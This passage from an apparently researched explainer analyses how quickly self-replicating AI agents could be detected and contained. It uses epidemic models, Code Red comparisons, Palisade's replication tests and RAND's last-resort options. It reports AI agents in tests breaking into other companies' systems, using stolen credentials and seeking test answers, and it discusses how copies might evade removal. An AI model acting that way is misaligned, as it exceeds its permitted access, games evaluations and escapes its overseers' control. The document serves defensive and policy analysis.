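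The agents had several of the things a self-copying agent would need. They controlled a machine belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal for about four days, held working credentials for several cloud services and could start new containers in Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI's account does not mention any attempt to copy the model's weights. An agent that found a machine with enough GPU memory could instead have tried to install a freely downloadable model, as Claude did in Palisade's tests, but there is no sign that any of them tried. They were looking for test answers, and a lasting copy would not obviously have helped with that.

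These incidents are evidence that AI agents can break into a defended company and keep working there for days, but not that they will try to escape. They also happened in tests, without the full safeguards of the AI companies' public products. OpenAI found that adding its public product's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack off-limits systems more than a hundredfold. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out such protections.

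Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI could still identify the model behind the attack and control access to it, and that a model which copied itself elsewhere would be a bigger loss of control. OpenAI stopped its models by shutting down jobs on its own computers. To stop escaped copies that carried their own weights, somebody would have to find each machine, then get its owner or hosting company to act.

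## How quickly could a replicating AI be found and contained?

Defenders might find the first copy of a self-copying AI within days but take years to remove every copy. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still spreading in 2026.

Finding the first copy, stopping the growth and removing the last copy are separate tasks that can take very different amounts of time. For an AI agent, all three depend on how fast it could copy itself outside a laboratory, which nobody has measured. But we can use a simple model to work out how quickly defenders would have to act at any given copying speed.

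### A model of growth and removal

Researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing computer systems, points out. If each copy makes *b* new copies a day and survives for *L* days on average, the reproduction number is *bL*, and

growth per day = *b* − 1/*L*.

The term 1/*L* is the share of copies that defenders remove each day. If it is larger than *b*, the population shrinks.

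This example uses an invented rate of *b* = 0.5, meaning each copy makes one new copy every two days. If copies last one day, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the population shrinks, but 1,000 copies still take about 14 days to fall to one. If copies last 11 days, the reproduction number is 5.5 and the population doubles about every 1.7 days.

Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from compromise to detection, was 11 days in 2024. The right value of *L* could well be higher, because dwell time excludes the clean-up and a median doesn't reflect how long the longest intrusions last.

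| Average survival | Reproduction number | Population, if *b* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.5 | Halves every 1.4 days |
| 2 days | 1 | Stays level |
| 5.5 days | 2.75 | Doubles every 2.2 days |
| 11 days | 5.5 | Doubles every 1.7 days |
| No removals | No limit | Doubles every 1.4 days |

The population stops growing when the survival time falls to 1/*b*, or two days in this example. Defenders who are far from that point gain little by speeding up. Halving the survival time from 11 days to 5.5 would be a big improvement for most security teams, but the population would still double every 2.2 days.

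Finding the first copy sooner makes a much bigger difference. If nobody removes anything, one copy becomes about 33 after one week and about 1,100 after two.

Suppose defenders notice after two weeks and from then on remove each copy after a day on average. Growth stops at once, but the population takes another two weeks to fall to about one copy. Even then, some copies could remain by chance, so starting from 1,000 copies, defenders would need about 18 days to be 95% sure that none were left.

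### Why a laboratory rate can't stand in for *b*

In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with a median detection time of 10 days from an older Mandiant report, and argue that new copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them. But the copying time comes from a laboratory, while the detection time comes from real companies. Outside the laboratory, an agent might spend most of its time looking for a suitable machine, which Palisade's agents never had to do.

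Success rates also varied by target. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself to the first machine in 19% of attempts. Starting from a copy, it reached a second machine in 9% of attempts and a third in 6%. The later copies weren't necessarily worse attackers, because each machine had a different flaw, and Air and colleagues say the copies mostly kept their abilities. Even in the same laboratory, the success rate on the first machine would have been a poor predictor of the rate on the third.

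Palisade also built a public simulator of how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. According to The Decoder, the simulator uses the copying times and success rates measured in those tests and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours.

That means doubling about every 53 minutes, which corresponds to a *b* of about 19, nearly 40 times the value in the example above. Defenders would have to remove each copy within about 75 minutes on average to keep the number of copies level. At that pace, there would be a billion copies in a little over a day. The world doesn't have a billion data-centre GPUs for them to run on, let alone poorly protected ones, so the assumption of unlimited targets would soon fail.

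To reach 13,000 copies, the simulation also has to assume that the copies spread about as well as Opus did. In the tests, however, Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, and Qwen was much less successful at making copies. Copies of an agent program that called Opus over the internet could spread that well, but Anthropic could cut off their access. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

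### How fast did defences have to be against Code Red?

On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours through a known flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how quickly defences would have had to act to contain it. They called a defence completely effective if, in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

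One defence against the worm blocks all traffic from any computer known to be infected, and it had to act within 20 minutes of each infection. Another recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. This second defence could wait up to two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to stop every copy.

The 20-minute limit is the break-even point of the model above, because a computer infected with Code Red took about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Any slower defence let the worm keep growing. For an AI agent that makes a copy every two days, the equivalent limit is two days. Scaling the two-hour limit in the same proportion would give defenders about 12 days to start blocking every copy, assuming as many vulnerable machines as Code Red had. An agent that slow would be much easier to contain than Code Red, provided that its copies had something in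 common that a filter could recognise.

Those limits assume that every computer on the internet has the defence. Moore and colleagues also tested filters that acted after two hours but covered only part of the internet. The worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable computers when three-quarters of customer networks used the filters. It infected less than 5% when only the 40 largest internet providers used them, because most traffic between other networks passed through those 40.

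Fast filtering could not make up for gaps in coverage. Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm that searched ten times as fast as Code Red, however quickly the filters acted. The worm still got through on the 0.3% of routes between networks that they missed.

This suggests that a few large companies acting together could do more against a self-copying AI than thousands of customers acting separately. But the comparison is loose, because the internet providers carried traffic between other people's computers, while a cloud provider can act only on machines in its own data centres.

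### When one company can stop every copy

In the model, defenders remove copies one at a time. But if all the copies depend on the same service, its owner could stop them all at once.

The main weakness of agent-copying systems is their reliance on a company's model. If every copy called the same company's model and the company could recognise their requests, it could stop 10,000 copies about as quickly as 10. But the copies might use thousands of stolen accounts, and the company would have to tell their requests apart from those of the accounts' real owners.

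The population could also recover from a few missed copies. If the company stopped 99% of a population that doubles every 1.7 days, the survivors would make up the loss in about 11 days. These would be the copies that the company's method had failed to recognise, so the method might work less well the second time. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that this sort of evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once it began, although it doesn't present such agents as a likely existential threat.

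No model provider can cut off an agent that copies its own weights. A public model library could delete the weights, but that would stop only agents that download them from the library, not those that copy the files from machine to machine.

Owning all the computers makes shutdown possible but not necessarily quick, as OpenAI's ten days in July 2026 showed.

### Scarce GPUs

A self-copying AI would eventually run short of machines, so its growth would slow down even if nobody noticed it. What happens next depends on whether defenders fix the machines they clean. If they only delete the copy, another copy can move in, and the population settles at

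share of usable machines occupied = 1 − 1/(*bL*).

With a reproduction number of 5.5, about 82% of suitable, badly protected machines would be running a copy at any time. If only 1,000 such machines existed in the world, about 820 would be running one, so a shortage of machines would limit the size of the outbreak but wouldn't end it.

If owners also fix the flaw that let the agent in, each clean-up permanently reduces the number of targets, and the agent population should eventually die out, though this can be slow. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most owners to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks.

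### Copies that change

Code Red's copies looked alike, so one filter could stop them all. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm had a different form, recognising its code would work no better than blocking infected computers one by one. In the example, this would reduce the time defenders have from 12 days to two. Palisade's agents already varied their methods from copy to copy.

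Adaptable copies might also keep returning to machines that are hard to break into, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did. In that case, blocking 90% of attempts may only delay them, unless somebody responds to the failed attempts. Cancelling a stolen credential is more dependable, because a copy can't regain access by retrying it.

### Slow hosts

Averages also hide the hosts slowest to act. Suppose defenders have stopped all further copying and 1,000 copies remain. Hosts that take an average of one day to remove a copy have 900 of them, and a host that takes an average of 20 days has the other 100. The first group falls to a single copy in about a week, while the second takes about three months.

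The slow host may also prevent defenders from stopping the growth. If one new copy in ten lands there and the rest last only a day, the average survival time is 2.9 days. With *b* = 0.5, the reproduction number is then 1.45, so the population grows.

### Would ordinary monitoring be enough?

Security experts who spoke to Live Science doubt that self-copying AI is an immediate threat, partly because the large file transfers would stand out on a monitored company network. Jeff Watkins, the AI consultant, is more worried about criminals who use AI than about AI systems "roaming the internet" by themselves.

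Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who tested household devices, expect a small self-copying AI to spread slowly, but they think it would be hard to shut down because there would be no central place to do so.

If the number of copies doubled every three days, owners would have to remove each copy within about four days on average to stop the growth. A company with a competent security team could often manage that, but the owner of a TV box probably wouldn't know it was infected. Starting from one device and with no removals, the population would reach a million in about two months, unless it ran out of devices first.

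The security experts are talking about monitored company networks and the Anthropic researchers about household devices, so both could turn out to be right. If so, a self-copying AI would do badly in well-run companies and persist elsewhere, as Conficker has.

Even for well-run companies, though, the experts are probably too optimistic. Suspicious traffic helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Hugging Face monitors its systems with AI but still took up to 58 hours to cut off OpenAI's agents. For an agent that copies itself every two days, that delay would give a reproduction number of about 1.2, slightly above the threshold of 1 at which growth stops.

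Most organisations would probably respond more slowly than Hugging Face did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim. Similar break-ins at less well-defended organisations could easily have done more damage. In 2025 the institute ran exercises in which participants responded to an AI company losing control of a model. It concluded that monitoring and response methods lag well behind what the models can do.

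### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic options that the US might be able to carry out quickly and alone against an AI that had spread worldwide. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover just a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

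Another option is to shut down the internet. The US might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But other computers keep their own records of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables.

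Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it. In the model, it would lower *b* without removing existing copies. Those copies might survive longer, because defenders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. One type would find and delete copies of the AI. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread by itself and use up the computing power the AI needs. He likens it to a self-replicating cryptojacking program that does useless calculations instead of mining.

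Criminals' malware already does something similar. The PCPJack worm deleted TeamPCP's tools from infected machines, and copies of Graboid kept switching off each other's miners. Neither case is encouraging, because the machines still had malware on them. Vermeer also warns that people could lose control of such software.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably work better when defenders know where the copies are. His paper therefore supports acting while there are still few enough copies to find.

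### Which defences does the record favour?

In the example with 11-day survival, halving either the copying rate *b* or the survival time *L* halves the reproduction number, but halving *b* slows growth more. The population would double every 4.4 days if defenders halved *b*, compared with every 2.2 days if they halved *L*. When removal is slow, as it usually is, it makes sense to start by making copies harder to create.

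Many of the measures for finding and containing a replicating AI are ordinary security practices. Customers can replace long-lived cloud keys with temporary credentials and fix known flaws in their software. Cloud providers can quarantine leaked keys quickly and keep GPU quotas low for accounts that have never used GPUs. All of these work even if nobody knows that a self-copying AI exists. They would do less against an agent that takes over GPU machines already running, so the owners of those machines have the most reason to restrict who can reach them.

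Requiring a person's approval can also block a route an AI could use to spread. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. According to IST, the maintainer spotted the attempt and refused. The npm worms spread quickly partly because nobody had to approve each release. People can be fooled or worn down, but requiring their approval limits copying to the speed at which they work.

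To remove copies faster, organisations need someone with the authority to act on an alert, and an automatic shutdown if that person doesn't respond. OpenAI is building a shutdown like this for its tests. It will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which does less harm in a test than on a customer's website.

Responders also need to fix the way in and cancel every exposed credential at once, which the Trivy team did not do.

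The large cloud and model providers would need to agree in advance on whom to call and what evidence to share, as GitHub and AWS have done for leaked keys. No such public arrangement covers self-copying AI. Responders would also need to know whose AI it was. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week to work out who was responsible.

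Prevention inside AI companies comes before finding and containing a replicating AI. IST found that in all of the summer's incidents, testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some way to reach the internet. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, recommends building security into systems from the start and strengthening safety culture.

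Company policies on self-replication have moved the other way. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, and OpenAI tracked the same ability when deciding whether to release a model. According to Air and colleagues, by May 2026 Anthropic had dropped that requirement and OpenAI had moved self-replication to a research category that no longer affects its release decisions.
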